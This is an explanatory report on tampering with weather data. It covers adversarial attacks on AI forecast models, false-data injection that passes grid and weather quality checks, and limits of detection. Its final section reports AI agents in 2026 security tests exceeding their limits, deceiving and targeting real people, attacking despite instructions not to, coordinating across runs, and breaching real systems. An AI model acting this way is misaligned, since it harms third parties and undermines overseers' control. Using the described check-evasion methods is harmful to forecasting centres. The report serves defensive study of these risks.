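The researchers are probably right that this particular test would fail in practice. Errors at neighbouring grid points resemble each other, so 5 million values contain much less information than 5 million independent ones would, and no real centre knows the normal size of its errors to within a fraction of a percent.

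But the test measures only the total amount of noise and ignores the pattern that makes the changes effective. In the published version, the researchers acknowledge that checking for physical inconsistencies might work better, because their method did not require the altered wind, pressure and temperature to be strictly consistent with one another. They add that real data aren't perfectly consistent either, and that extreme weather looks abnormal by definition.

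### From a satellite to the grid

The study's biggest gap is that it altered the finished analysis. An attacker who controlled a satellite could alter only its measurements, which would then go through the usual checks and data assimilation. Each channel covers a deep layer of air, so the attacker couldn't use it to set the temperature and wind separately at each height.

Imgrund and colleagues reply that they let the attacker add only a little noise, and that this limit is conservative and realistic. Their reply addresses the size of the changes but not their pattern. An attacker would need false measurements that still produced the right pattern after assimilation, and the study doesn't show that such measurements exist. The researchers expect further statistical processing of the forecast to offer little protection, because it would start from the corrupted result.

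Timing is another difficulty, because the attacker would have to choose the changes before the centre had produced the analysis. The researchers say the attacker could use an earlier forecast instead, but they don't report how much this would weaken the effect.

The researchers also assumed white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's structure and parameters. They reasonably defended this assumption by pointing out that developers have published many of the leading models. Without such access, an attacker would have to learn by trial and error, and would get few trials because a weather model might run only every 12 hours. The researchers calculated that 1,000 attempts, a low number for this kind of attack, would take 500 days. An attacker could try to build an approximate copy from the model's published forecasts, but that would be slow too. Keeping a model secret would make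 the attack much harder but not impossible.

Finally, the researchers changed only one forecast at a time. Weather centres issue new forecasts several times a day, and people would soon stop believing in a storm that appeared in one and vanished from the next. An attacker would have to keep up the deception until people had acted on it. The researchers agree that this makes the task more complex, but suggest that persistence could also help an attacker, because each analysis carries forward the effect of earlier observations. They did not test this.

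### An independent rerun

Ueyama and colleagues were instead looking for small physical interventions that might one day reduce extreme rain, and they ran the published attack to compare it with their own method. They used the 219 extreme-rain cases from 2022. They did not repeat the attack exactly, because they changed only temperature and wind, at only one of the two input times, and looked at the next 12-hour forecast.

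Even so, the attack removed 95 percent of the forecast rain on average and brought every extreme value below the threshold. This is good independent support for the finding that small computed changes can control GenCast's rain forecasts.

The changes were physically odd, however. They were largest high in the atmosphere, although this kind of heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. In the forecasts for India and Mozambique, the rain almost vanished and did not increase nearby. Imgrund and colleagues called their changes and the resulting forecasts plausible, but they were describing a single storm, so the later study is the better test.

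An odd pattern would be a useful clue, but a centre couldn't rely on finding one. The method that Ueyama and colleagues developed for their own purpose reduced the rain by 31 to 85 percent, depending on its strength, with changes that looked more like real weather.

The researchers also tested the input changes computed for GenCast on GraphCast, another Google model with a different design. In three examples, the changes reduced the forecast rain in India and Brazil, but did not reduce rain from a typhoon in Japan enough. If changes carry over between models, an attacker might not need to know the target model exactly. Three examples are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and the researchers did not test NOAA's GraphCast-based operational model.

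### Other models

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts 20 weather variables. With white-box access to the model, they altered a starting state from ERA5 to try to make the 24-hour forecast resemble a weather state from four days later. When they put no limit on the changes, the forecast temperatures came closer to this false target than to the true weather. The researchers consider this version impractical because a meteorologist could readily spot the discrepancies in the data.

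They then changed only the temperature two metres above the ground and got a similar result. When they also confined the changes to South America, the forecast there changed, but its temperatures did not fully match the target. They suspect that the model mixes information from neighbouring regions, which dilutes a local change.

Arif and colleagues describe their changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. By their measure, the worldwide temperature change was 0.565 times as large as the noise, and the South American one 0.105 times. But this measure adds up the random noise over all 20 variables and the whole globe, while the computed changes affected one variable, and in the second case only about 6 percent of the grid. Their formula also gives the typical change at the points they altered:

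typical change = ratio × 0.3 × √(1 / share of values altered)

The random noise has a size of 0.3 standard deviations of each variable. For the worldwide change, the share is 1/20 and the typical change is 0.76 standard deviations. For South America, the typical change is 0.59 standard deviations. Where the researchers altered the temperature, they typically altered it at least about twice as much as the random noise did.

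This makes it hard to accept the claim that the changes are imperceptible. Across the globe and the seasons, near-surface temperature has a standard deviation of roughly 20 °C. If the study used the usual scaling, the typical change was more than 10 °C, well above the 7.5 °C limit in ECMWF's check on two-metre temperatures. The study included no detection test, and its results appear to come from a single starting state. It adds a second model to those that an attacker can steer, but it's weak evidence that anyone could do so unnoticed.

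*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this conflict between control and concealment. It uses a regional AI model with daily rain and temperature at 1,320 grid points in North America, again with white-box access. An attacker wants to change the forecast in one place without disturbing it elsewhere, keep the altered data close to the original, and preserve the normal relationships between weather at neighbouring places and times. Existing methods did poorly at meeting all three goals together. One produced a false forecast of heavy rain in Iowa but left noticeable changes in the data for other regions.

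Deng and colleagues report that their method kept the data more natural with comparable success, so more natural data need not make an attack less successful. They also point out that the GenCast attack applies only to diffusion models, which build a forecast from random noise. Its results may not carry over to operational models of other types.

An attacker could also alter the finished forecast, which no check on observations could detect. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) examines this kind of attack on software that finds the tracks of tropical cyclones in a forecast. A standard attack method tended to scatter false cyclones across the map, which would make the tampering easier to notice.

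### Are physics-based models harder to mislead?

AI weather models amplify small random errors more slowly than physics-based models do. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how errors grow in the two kinds of model. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two because small, fast motions in the air amplified them, which is known as the butterfly effect. In the AI models, such errors grew much more slowly, at a rate that didn't depend on their initial size. Larger errors grew similarly in both kinds of model.

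Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the lack of a butterfly effect in AI weather models to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They ran several versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather with different step lengths. With one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in a physics-based model, but the useful range of the forecast fell from 9.3 to 2.0 days. So the lack of a butterfly effect seems to be part of why AI forecasts are accurate.

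None of this contradicts the GenCast results, because a random error almost never has the most harmful pattern. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) started five models, including ECMWF's AIFS and GraphCast, from data with added random noise as large as each variable's normal variation. Such tests are useful for studying faults, but a model can pass them and still be easy to steer with computed changes.

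Mahendran and colleagues accept that a harmful pattern could exist for a physics-based model too, but argue that finding it would take too much time and money to be feasible. For GenCast, the search took Ueyama and colleagues only about 14 seconds per case.

But "not feasible" may be too strong. Forecasting centres already use adjoint models, which work backwards from a forecast to estimate how sensitive it was to each part of the starting state. The white paper itself describes them as a mainstay of physics-based forecasting. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes them as expensive to build and maintain for complex systems. Weather modification researchers have also used physics-based models to look for small changes that would weaken typhoons or heavy rain, though this took a lot of computing power. The difficulty therefore protects better against a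 fraudster than against a state with its own forecasting centre.

A direct comparison would put the same altered data into an AI model and a physics-based model. Ueyama and colleagues suggest this as a more rigorous test for future work, but expect complications. A physics-based model needs a starting state in which wind, pressure and temperature are in balance, and changes that upset the balance may die away quickly. If they do, the physics-based forecast could stay close to the truth while the AI forecast went wrong.

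Staff would then at least see that the two forecasts disagreed. But Imgrund and colleagues warn that disagreement wouldn't prove tampering, because AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

### Forecasting directly from observations

Data assimilation is the main obstacle to turning these experiments into a real attack, but models that forecast directly from observations do not use it. ECMWF's GraphDOP, for example, learned only from observations, according to *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026). Such a model learns the whole process, from assimilation to the final correction of the forecast, which forecasting centres now carry out in separate, hand-designed steps. Google's WeatherNext 3 already does this in part.

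Imgrund and colleagues predict that an attacker could then compute changes to individual observations, because the calculation could run back through a direct model to the measurements. With today's models, the attacker would also have to work out what assimilation would do to a false measurement. The prediction is plausible, but none of the studies described above tested it.

The GenCast experiment also left out a limit on the attacker, who could change only the observations they controlled and not the whole grid. As a rough estimate, an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the inputs in the example with 5 million inputs, and changed each by one unit in the harmful direction, would have a total effect of 50,000 units. That is a hundredth of the full effect, but still more than 20 times what random errors of the same size in all the inputs would typically cause. A real model might be less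 affected, because it could learn to rely on other instruments that measure the same thing.

A direct model also has no built-in background to supply the expected values that today's most important checks depend on. A centre that used only a direct model would need to get those values from another source, such as the model's own previous forecast.

Other projects keep the analysis but use AI to produce it. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* describes a method that starts from a learned model of plausible weather and adjusts it to fit scattered observations. Researchers have used it to map surface weather at kilometre scale from station data. This approach still produces an analysis that people can inspect. But if AI also performs that step, an attacker may find it easier to work backwards through it than through today's assimilation systems.

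Forecasting directly from observations could also help defenders. Mahendran and colleagues explain that methods for finding the causes of an AI forecast can currently trace it only to values on the analysis grid. With a direct model, they would trace it to particular measurements, such as the radiances from one satellite. If a forecast of a violent storm depended almost entirely on one instrument, staff would know which data to examine first. These methods are not fully reliable, because small changes in the input can alter the explanation without altering the forecast, and an attacker could exploit this to mislead investigators.

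## Why can checks made for accidental errors miss deliberate ones?

Ordinary quality control assumes that instruments fail separately, so when several agree, they are probably right. Someone who controls several instruments can make them agree on a false value. Engineers have studied this problem longest in electricity grids, where researchers showed in 2009 that some false data do not change the result of the standard test for bad readings. Engineers have also worked out how to restore detection, and weather services already have part of that protection because they compare observations with a forecast.

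### The independence assumption

Suppose four neighbouring stations all read about 5 °C above the background forecast. Either the forecast is wrong or all four readings are. If 1 percent of readings contain gross errors, independently of one another, the chance that all four readings are wrong is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Even if the forecast is wrong by 5 °C only once in 10,000 times, that is still 10,000 times as likely as four gross errors, so the centre should accept the readings.

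If there is also a one in 10,000 chance that a single cause has altered all four stations' readings, the two explanations are equally likely, and the agreement between the stations no longer helps the centre choose between them. That cause could be an accident, such as dust blocking several rain gauges at once, or deliberate tampering.

*Atmospheric Data Quality Control and Its Impact on Data Assimilation* (Lorenc, 2009) describes how the Met Office, the British weather service, uses this kind of agreement. The background check gives each observation a probability of gross error. The method then revises that probability by comparing the observation with its neighbours, and rejects the observation if the revised probability is above 50 percent. An observation that would have failed on its own can therefore pass if its neighbours agree with it. The neighbour check in the ESA lecture goes further,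 because it judges each observation on the assumption that all the others are true.

Forecasting centres have good reason to give so much weight to agreement between stations. In the storms of December 1999, it was the best evidence that the pressure readings were right and the forecast was wrong. A centre that stopped relying on that agreement would be harder to deceive, but it would also miss more storms.

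Deliberate errors may depend on the weather too. The ranchers in Colorado and Kansas needed their gauges to fail when it rained, whereas a broken gauge also fails on dry days. Lorenc points out that the method needs prior estimates of what erroneous observations look like. Centres can get these from years of ordinary faults, but they have no comparable record of deliberate changes. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, note that engineers of industrial control systems usually assume disturbances stay within known bounds or follow a known probability distribution, but an attacker has no reason to keep to either.

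Even accidental errors aren't always independent. Tavolato and Isaksen report that when ECMWF began using hourly pressure reports in 1998, isolated stations with a constant bias harmed the analysis. Suppose a station reports 12 times in 12 hours, and the background and each reading have an error standard deviation of 1 hPa. If the system treats the 12 errors as independent, the station's average appears to have an error standard deviation of only 0.29 hPa and gets 92 percent of the weight in the analysis. But if all 12 readings share the same error, they contain no more information than one reading and should together get 50 percent.

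*Variational assimilation of time sequences of surface observations with serially correlated errors* (Järvinen, Andersson and Bouttier, 1999) describes ECMWF's solution. The system reduced the weight of the average of a station's readings relative to their changes over time, and accepted or rejected the whole sequence together. ECMWF abandoned this after it introduced an automatic bias correction for pressure stations in 2005. The problem then came back in tests of looser limits, with the Antarctic station whose altitude was probably wrong, and in tests of a reanalysis, with a station on a Pacific island. Each time, a single isolated station caused the problem by repeating the same accidental error.

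### How grid operators test their meters

The control centre of an electricity grid needs to know how power is flowing before it can decide, for example, whether to increase a generator's output. Meters at substations and on power lines send it readings, and a computer combines them into one estimate of the grid's state. This process, called state estimation, resembles data assimilation, except that the standard version does not use a background forecast.

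In the simplified model that engineers often use, the readings depend on the state in a linear way:

readings = H × state + errors

The state is a list of voltage angles, one for each junction of the grid, and differences between these angles drive power along the lines. H is a table of numbers that gives the reading each meter should show for any possible state. It follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. A grid has more meters than unknown angles, so the computer looks for the state that fits all the readings best, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then calculates what is left over:

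residual = readings − H × estimated state

If the residuals are too large, at least one reading is probably bad. Suppose three meters measure the same power flow, each with an error standard deviation of 1 megawatt, and they read 50, 51 and 58. The best estimate is the average, 53, so the residuals are −3, −2 and +5, and the sum of their squares is 38. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, this sum would exceed 9.2 only 1 percent of the time. A centre that accepts a 1 percent false-alarm rate would therefore set its limit at 9.2, and these readings would fail the check. The software can then remove 58, the reading with the largest residual, which leaves two readings that agree to within 1 megawatt.

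This last step works poorly when several bad readings are related, because the largest residual may then belong to a good meter. In the 1980s, engineers therefore developed methods that examine groups of suspect readings together. These methods seemed likely to work against an attacker too, since false readings from one person are also related.

### False data that fit the grid

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found that all of these methods shared a weakness. Even those with sophisticated ways of identifying bad readings first used the size of the residual to decide whether there were any.

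Their theorem concerns readings that would have passed the test before anyone altered them. If a is the list of changes to the readings, the altered readings also pass whenever

a = H × c

for some list of numbers c. The estimated state is then wrong by exactly c.

Adding H × c to the readings changes them as a real change of c in the grid's state would. The estimate moves by c, the predicted readings move by H × c, and the residual stays the same. The altered readings match a possible state of the grid, so they fit the model as well as the true readings did. A stricter limit on the residual doesn't help, because the false data add nothing to it. The variance test on GenCast's inputs had a related weakness, since it also measured the size of a discrepancy and ignored its pattern.

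The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The attacker has to know H, which changes whenever operators take equipment out of service for maintenance or a line fails. Normally only the control centre has this information. The attacker also has to alter every reading for which the change is not zero, and many of the meters are in guarded substations. In the 2011 journal version, the researchers add that experienced operators might notice a problem that the software did not detect.

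Another limit is that the false data is calculated from a linear model. Real power flows are nonlinear, especially in large grids, so the false data may have less effect there. Liu and colleagues mention that Sandberg and others later extended the idea to a nonlinear model, with the narrower aim of falsifying one power flow without setting off an alarm.

If a grid has m meters and n unknown state variables, an attacker who controls more than m − n of the meters can always find a change that passes the check. One standard test grid has 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, so an attacker would need to control more than about 820 meters to have this guarantee. In simulations of this grid, however, ten meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable. Each meter responds to only a small part of the grid, so an attacker can falsify the estimate for one part without changing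 most of the readings.

An attacker with access to only a few particular meters may be unable to change their readings and leave the residual exactly the same. But the test has to tolerate ordinary measurement errors, and Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could still introduce errors within this tolerance. The effects were larger in large grids than in small ones.

### What protecting some of the meters achieves

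The same equation shows how to restore detection. Suppose the operator secures some meters so that nobody can alter them. If these meters are enough to determine the whole state by themselves, any false state would require a change in at least one of their readings, so no change to the other meters can pass the test exactly.

If the grid's state has n unknowns, at least n meters need protection, since fewer readings cannot determine them all. For the test grid with 300 junctions, that is about 300 of the 1,122 meters, or 27 percent. The choice of meters also matters, because securing 300 in one part of the grid would leave the state of the rest undetermined. Liu and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Bobba and others with a lower bound on the number of meters to protect.

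Protected meters have errors too, so they reliably expose a false state only if it differs from the true one by more than those errors. The operator also has to be right about which meters are secure.

In the same year, Kosut and others proposed a defence that needs no protected meters. It uses advance knowledge of which states of the grid are likely, because false readings may fit the grid perfectly and still describe a state that is very unusual for it.

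### How many compromised sensors are too many?

Fawzi and colleagues asked what an operator can do without knowing which sensors an attacker controls. In their model, the attacker can make those sensors report any values. The operator knows how the system changes from one moment to the next and collects readings over several time steps.

An operator can be sure of recovering the true state only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. Suppose five thermometers measure a room at 17 °C, and an attacker makes two of them read 22 °C. The median is still 17 °C. If the attacker changes a third thermometer to 22 °C, the median becomes 22 °C. No other formula would reliably do better, because a room at 22 °C with two false thermometers could produce the same readings.

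In principle, almost every linear system can reach this limit, which is two compromised sensors out of five or 49 out of 100. But "almost every" refers to systems chosen at random, and a real network may tolerate far fewer. A network can tolerate an attack exactly when every possible difference between two states affects more than twice as many sensors as the attacker controls. If a pool of cold air reaches only five of 10,000 stations, the network can tolerate two compromised sensors, not 4,999. Collecting readings over time helps, because other stations also register the cold air if it moves.

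Even this is optimistic, because the theorem assumes that the model is perfect and that the uncompromised sensors have no errors. In practice, a sensor does not help if it responds to a difference too weakly to measure.

Finding the compromised sensors is also hard. The best method looks for the smallest set of sensors whose corruption could explain the readings, but the number of possible sets doubles with each added sensor. Lorenc describes the same problem in weather data, where checking every combination of good and bad observations is impractical for more than a few observations. Fawzi and colleagues suggest minimising the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that have them. Computers can do this efficiently, though this method may tolerate fewer compromised sensors.

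Minimising the total absolute size of the misfits (the L1 norm) is closely related to using the Huber norm, which ECMWF already applies to many observations. *Robust data assimilation using L1 and Huber norms* (2015) develops a general framework for both penalties. It addresses large errors in some of the observations, where limiting each observation's influence helps most. This limit does much less against many small errors in the same direction.

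*Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proved that the limit of one half still holds if the attacker switches between sensors. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) considers compromised sensors that cooperate, so their errors are related in both space and time. An operator then needs a long enough series of readings to identify the good sensors reliably, and a forecasting centre with a deadline may not have one.

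According to *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025), the median and similar methods can do poorly against some attacks, and none can guarantee an accurate result when the number of attacked sensors is unknown. The paper favours machine-learning methods that look for anomalies, because these need no assumption about that number. However, they rely on comparison with normal data, which an attacker can try to imitate.

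*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a weaker attacker, who can use a compromised sensor's measurement to decide what it reports but usually cannot see what the other sensors measure or report. This makes it much harder to keep the false data consistent across sensors.

### What carries over to weather

The biggest difference between a grid and a forecasting centre is that the centre has a background, which is a forecast it made before the observations arrived. The grid test only checks whether the meters are consistent with one another, while a weather centre also compares its observations with the background. According to Lorenc, the background is usually the most important source of information for checking observations.

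The result about protected meters explains why this helps so much, because the background works like a complete set of protected but imprecise meters. It gives a value for every variable at every point of the model's grid, and nobody can change it by altering the latest observations. False observations that agree perfectly with one another still disagree with the background, so no false state can leave all the departures unchanged.

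Comparing readings with the background forecast limits how large an undetected false change can be, but small changes can still go undetected. Suppose the forecast's typical error is 1 °C and all the thermometers in a region read 5 °C too high. Even if they agree with each other, their average differs from the forecast by five times its typical error. If they all read 0.5 °C too high, the difference is only half the typical error, which happens all the time for innocent reasons.

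The background is not completely independent of the data either, because false observations that the centre accepted earlier can shift it, as those from the Antarctic station did.

Although the atmosphere is nonlinear, small changes in the weather grow almost linearly over a few hours, and 4D-Var relies on this by solving a series of linear approximations. The grid theorem is therefore a reasonable guide only when the changes are small. The weather equivalent of H is also far more complicated than a grid's. It includes the forecast model and the calculation of satellite radiances, and it changes with the weather.

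The variety of observations should also help defenders. Warm air over Germany affects the readings of thermometers, balloons, aircraft and several kinds of satellite instrument, owned by different organisations. The condition that Fawzi and colleagues derived implies that a region with so many independent sensors can tolerate many compromised ones, while a remote part of Antarctica, which has few sensors, can tolerate hardly any.

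Counting instruments can give a false sense of safety. Fawzi and colleagues treat a compromised communication link as a compromised sensor, so if an attacker takes control of a processing centre that handles 20 instruments, it counts as 20 compromised sensors. They also show that engineers can make some systems more tolerant of attacks by changing how they control them, but forecasters can't do this because they don't control the atmosphere.

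All of this is reasoning by analogy. No published study appears to have run deliberately falsified observations through a weather centre's checks and data assimilation and measured how many were accepted. The closest experiments, by Imgrund et al. and Arif et al., altered the finished analysis instead of the observations.

### One station or many

Four researchers, one of whom works on ECMWF's AIFS, argue in a July 2026 opinion article for MIT Technology Review that human monitoring or current statistical methods can usually catch tampering with a single weather station (Kuglitsch, Dramsch and colleagues, *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*). They are more worried about someone remotely changing the readings of many stations at once, each by an amount that looks plausible on its own. They write that existing quality control struggles to catch this. Careful checks can take hours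 or days, while forecasts have to go out on schedule.

There is good evidence that spatial consistency tests can catch an error at a single station when the error is large and the station has neighbours. In a Norwegian experiment, the strictest version of the test caught almost all the inserted errors of 5 °C but almost none of those of 0.5 °C.

The Paris case is weaker support than it seems because, according to the article, the weather enthusiasts noticed the anomalies by chance. Known cases also cannot show what "usually" happens, because they exclude any tampering that went unnoticed.

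Theory supports the claim about many stations, but there is little direct evidence for it. The grid results show that coordinated false data can defeat a consistency test, but only one that doesn't use a background. The simulations of rain gauges blocked in clusters are more direct evidence, but newer methods handled them better, so the weakness may not be permanent. The Norwegian experiments don't settle it because their inserted errors were not coordinated.

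Even crude tampering at several stations can last about a year, as it did in Linfen and in the Colorado and Kansas scheme, although in Linfen the monitoring network's own data gave the first warning. Neither case tested a forecasting centre's checks, which compare far more kinds of data.

Coordination can make tampering easier to find if someone looks at the stations together. Suppose 100 stations all read 0.5 °C too high, and the observation and background errors are each 1 °C. The typical departure (the difference between observation and background) at any one station is 1.4 °C, so the shift would not stand out there. If all the errors were independent, the average departure across the 100 stations would typically be 0.14 °C without tampering, and the shift would be about 3.5 times that size.

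But the background errors at neighbouring stations are correlated because they come from the same forecast. If all 100 stations share the same background error, their average departure is typically about 1 °C, so a shift of 0.5 °C again does not stand out. Averaging over several weeks would help, since forecast errors vary from day to day. Even then, a forecast model that was always half a degree too cold in that region would produce the same departures as the shift.

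## What could an adversarial AI do that human tamperers have not?

There is no public case of an AI system corrupting weather observations. The human tamperers described earlier needed little skill, because they wanted only a false high temperature or a dry rain gauge, and most of them tampered with the instrument in person. Altering many readings slightly, so that they all pass a forecasting centre's checks, would take expertise and persistence that those people did not show. AI systems gained a lot of both in 2026, but it is much less certain that they could get access to the data.

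### Two meanings of "adversarial AI"

An AI system can be adversarial because a hostile person or state directs it, in which case the motive is human and the AI is a tool. This already happens in computer crime. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report records state-level actors using AI for semi-autonomous cyberattacks.

A system can also be adversarial because it pursues an aim its operators did not intend. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relays media reports of a small example from Australia. A user asked an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to book a place in an early gym class. The agent hacked into the gym's system and cancelled another person's reservation, which the user had not intended.

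The difference affects detection. Unlikely bets and suspicious insurance policies helped expose the tampering in Paris and Colorado. If an AI system altered data for a reason of its own, there might be no bet or policy to find. This is an inference from the human cases, since no published study seems to apply the second meaning to weather observations.

The published attacks on AI weather models assume an attacker with expertise, knowledge of the model, persistence and access to the data. For each of these, tests in 2026 demonstrated some of the abilities an AI would need, others can reasonably be inferred, and the rest are conjecture.

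### Expertise

Mahendran and colleagues point out in their white paper that designing the attack on Google's GenCast model took knowledge of data assimilation, error detection and the model's calculations. They add that carrying it out would in most cases also require a security breach. An attacker would therefore usually need to understand both weather forecasting and computer security.

The evidence on computer security is much better. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combining about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure whether a model can exploit a software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend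 since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Even three months is a clear jump, so the benchmarks demonstrate this improvement.

It is less clear how much better the model is at finding unknown flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a code library that many people had already audited, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

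Epoch AI also expects that if such abilities become widely available, system owners will have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Weather services would presumably face the same pressure, though Epoch AI doesn't discuss them. Old systems, such as the US Navy's processor of satellite data, would be the hardest to protect.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, as Quinn noted in a news report on the tests. ECMWF, with its layered defences, presumably belongs in that category, so the idea that an AI could breach it is conjecture.

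There is less evidence about expertise in forecasting. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026) describes a September meeting on AI agents that plan, write and run code and improve their own results with limited human oversight. These agents are beginning to change how scientists model the Earth, though the meeting also discussed their shortcomings. It is reasonable to infer that such an agent could help with the programming in the published experiments. But those experiments did not establish whether any false measurements would produce the harmful pattern after data assimilation, and whether an AI could find such measurements is conjecture.

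### Knowledge of the model

Model theft is probably the threat that AI changes least, because most leading weather models are already public. Mahendran and colleagues consider attempts to steal a model largely irrelevant to ECMWF for this reason.

If a model is secret, the attacker has to learn about it from its forecasts, which may appear only twice a day. A more capable attacker might need fewer attempts but could not make the centre run its model more often. This too is an inference, since none of the published experiments used an AI agent as the attacker.

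### Persistence

An attacker would have to keep up the deception through several analyses to keep a false forecast believable. The best evidence that AI systems can keep up a deception comes from an incident at AISI in July 2026.

UK AISI tested how well seven models could solve a security exercise on simulated networks. To measure their full ability, it allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, in 10 of the 122 runs, in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

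Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. The behaviour varied a lot between models, at least on this exercise.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and the agents tried to deceive real people, although nobody had told them to. UK AISI attributes the deception to the persistent pursuit of a difficult goal. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its limits, but agents also exceeded their limits in runs without this fault. One agent left messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents used accounts and material it had left behind.

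The incident demonstrates persistence, deception and a little cooperation, but not an ability to stay hidden. The institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and a member of the public recognised the most serious attempt for what it was. AISI found no resulting harm, though it thinks harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. Someone corrupting observations would have to go unnoticed for as long as the false forecast mattered, which is harder than making repeated attempts.

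AISI was also unsure whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a simulation that could not affect anyone. The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 had made of its own work just before the most serious action, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue.

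Mythos 5 attacked in every trial, even with all 16 additions, although when asked separately it usually acknowledged after about four additions that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested.

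These results matter most for an AI with an unintended aim. They show that a model can state a limit correctly and then ignore it. Mythos 5 also often justified its actions by arguing, on weak grounds, that its targets were simulated, and the researchers warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitoring system that reads it.

### Access to the data

AI agents have entered real computer systems without permission. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported three incidents involving its model Claude that month and later found a fourth, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was running without its usual safeguards, and the testers had told it that it was in a simulation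 without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not mean the risk is four in 481 million. The first stage of the search kept only the 9.2 million records, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access. In most of the others, the model probably had no opportunity to reach an outside system. The search also left out AISI's incident.

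The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. Legal experts have questioned whether the EU's AI Act covers incidents during testing, because it exempts research.

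None of these accounts mentions a weather service among the organisations affected. They show that agents can enter some real systems under test conditions. It is fairly safe to infer that the same abilities would work against some system in the weather network, since people broke into NOAA's computers in 2014. But after entering a network, an attacker would still need to take further steps to alter an observation.

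Software cannot cover a rain gauge or heat the air around a thermometer, so an AI would mainly be useful for tampering with data in transmission, at processing centres or in archives. There is no public record of anyone falsifying weather observations at those points, so past human tampering is a poor guide to what such an attempt would look like.

### AI agents inside the forecasting chain

An AI agent that already works for a forecasting centre might not need to break in to corrupt its inputs. AISI warns in general terms that capable agents with privileged access could cause harm by going beyond their authorised scope. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise says its findings matter outside testing partly because models are increasingly used for long, unsupervised tasks. How far this applies to weather forecasting depends on what centres allow agents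 to do.

AI has many uses in forecasting, but most of them don't involve agents. Eos' *The AI Revolution in Weather Forecasting Is Here* describes how AI could be used in each of five steps, from collecting observations to communicating the forecast. ECMWF's daily AI model and the direct-observation models in its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) only turn inputs into a forecast. They don't choose their own tasks or operate other software, so evidence about how agents behave doesn't apply to them.

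ECMWF's published work on agents concerns the people who use its data. *From question to forecast* (3 December 2026) explains that newcomers struggle to find the right dataset, and explores "skills" that would let an AI agent help them find and access it. Such an agent could presumably retrieve the wrong data for a user, but it would have no obvious way to change the observations that enter the analysis.

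No public account appears to describe an agent that selects or corrects observations for an operational forecast. Centres do correct data automatically, as when ECMWF reverses a faulty wind report from a Boeing 787, but that correction follows a fixed rule that staff can read and test. Centres may not yet use agents with permission to change observations, so the danger from them is conjectural. If a centre introduced one, the AISI results would be a good reason not to rely on instructions alone to limit it.

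Mistakes can also enter after the forecast is finished. Ars Technica's *The weather and climate science AI revolution isn't revolutionary* (2026) describes a forecast map published by an office of the US National Weather Service that showed nonexistent places in Idaho, including one called "Whata Bod". The map contained these errors even though no one had falsified an observation.

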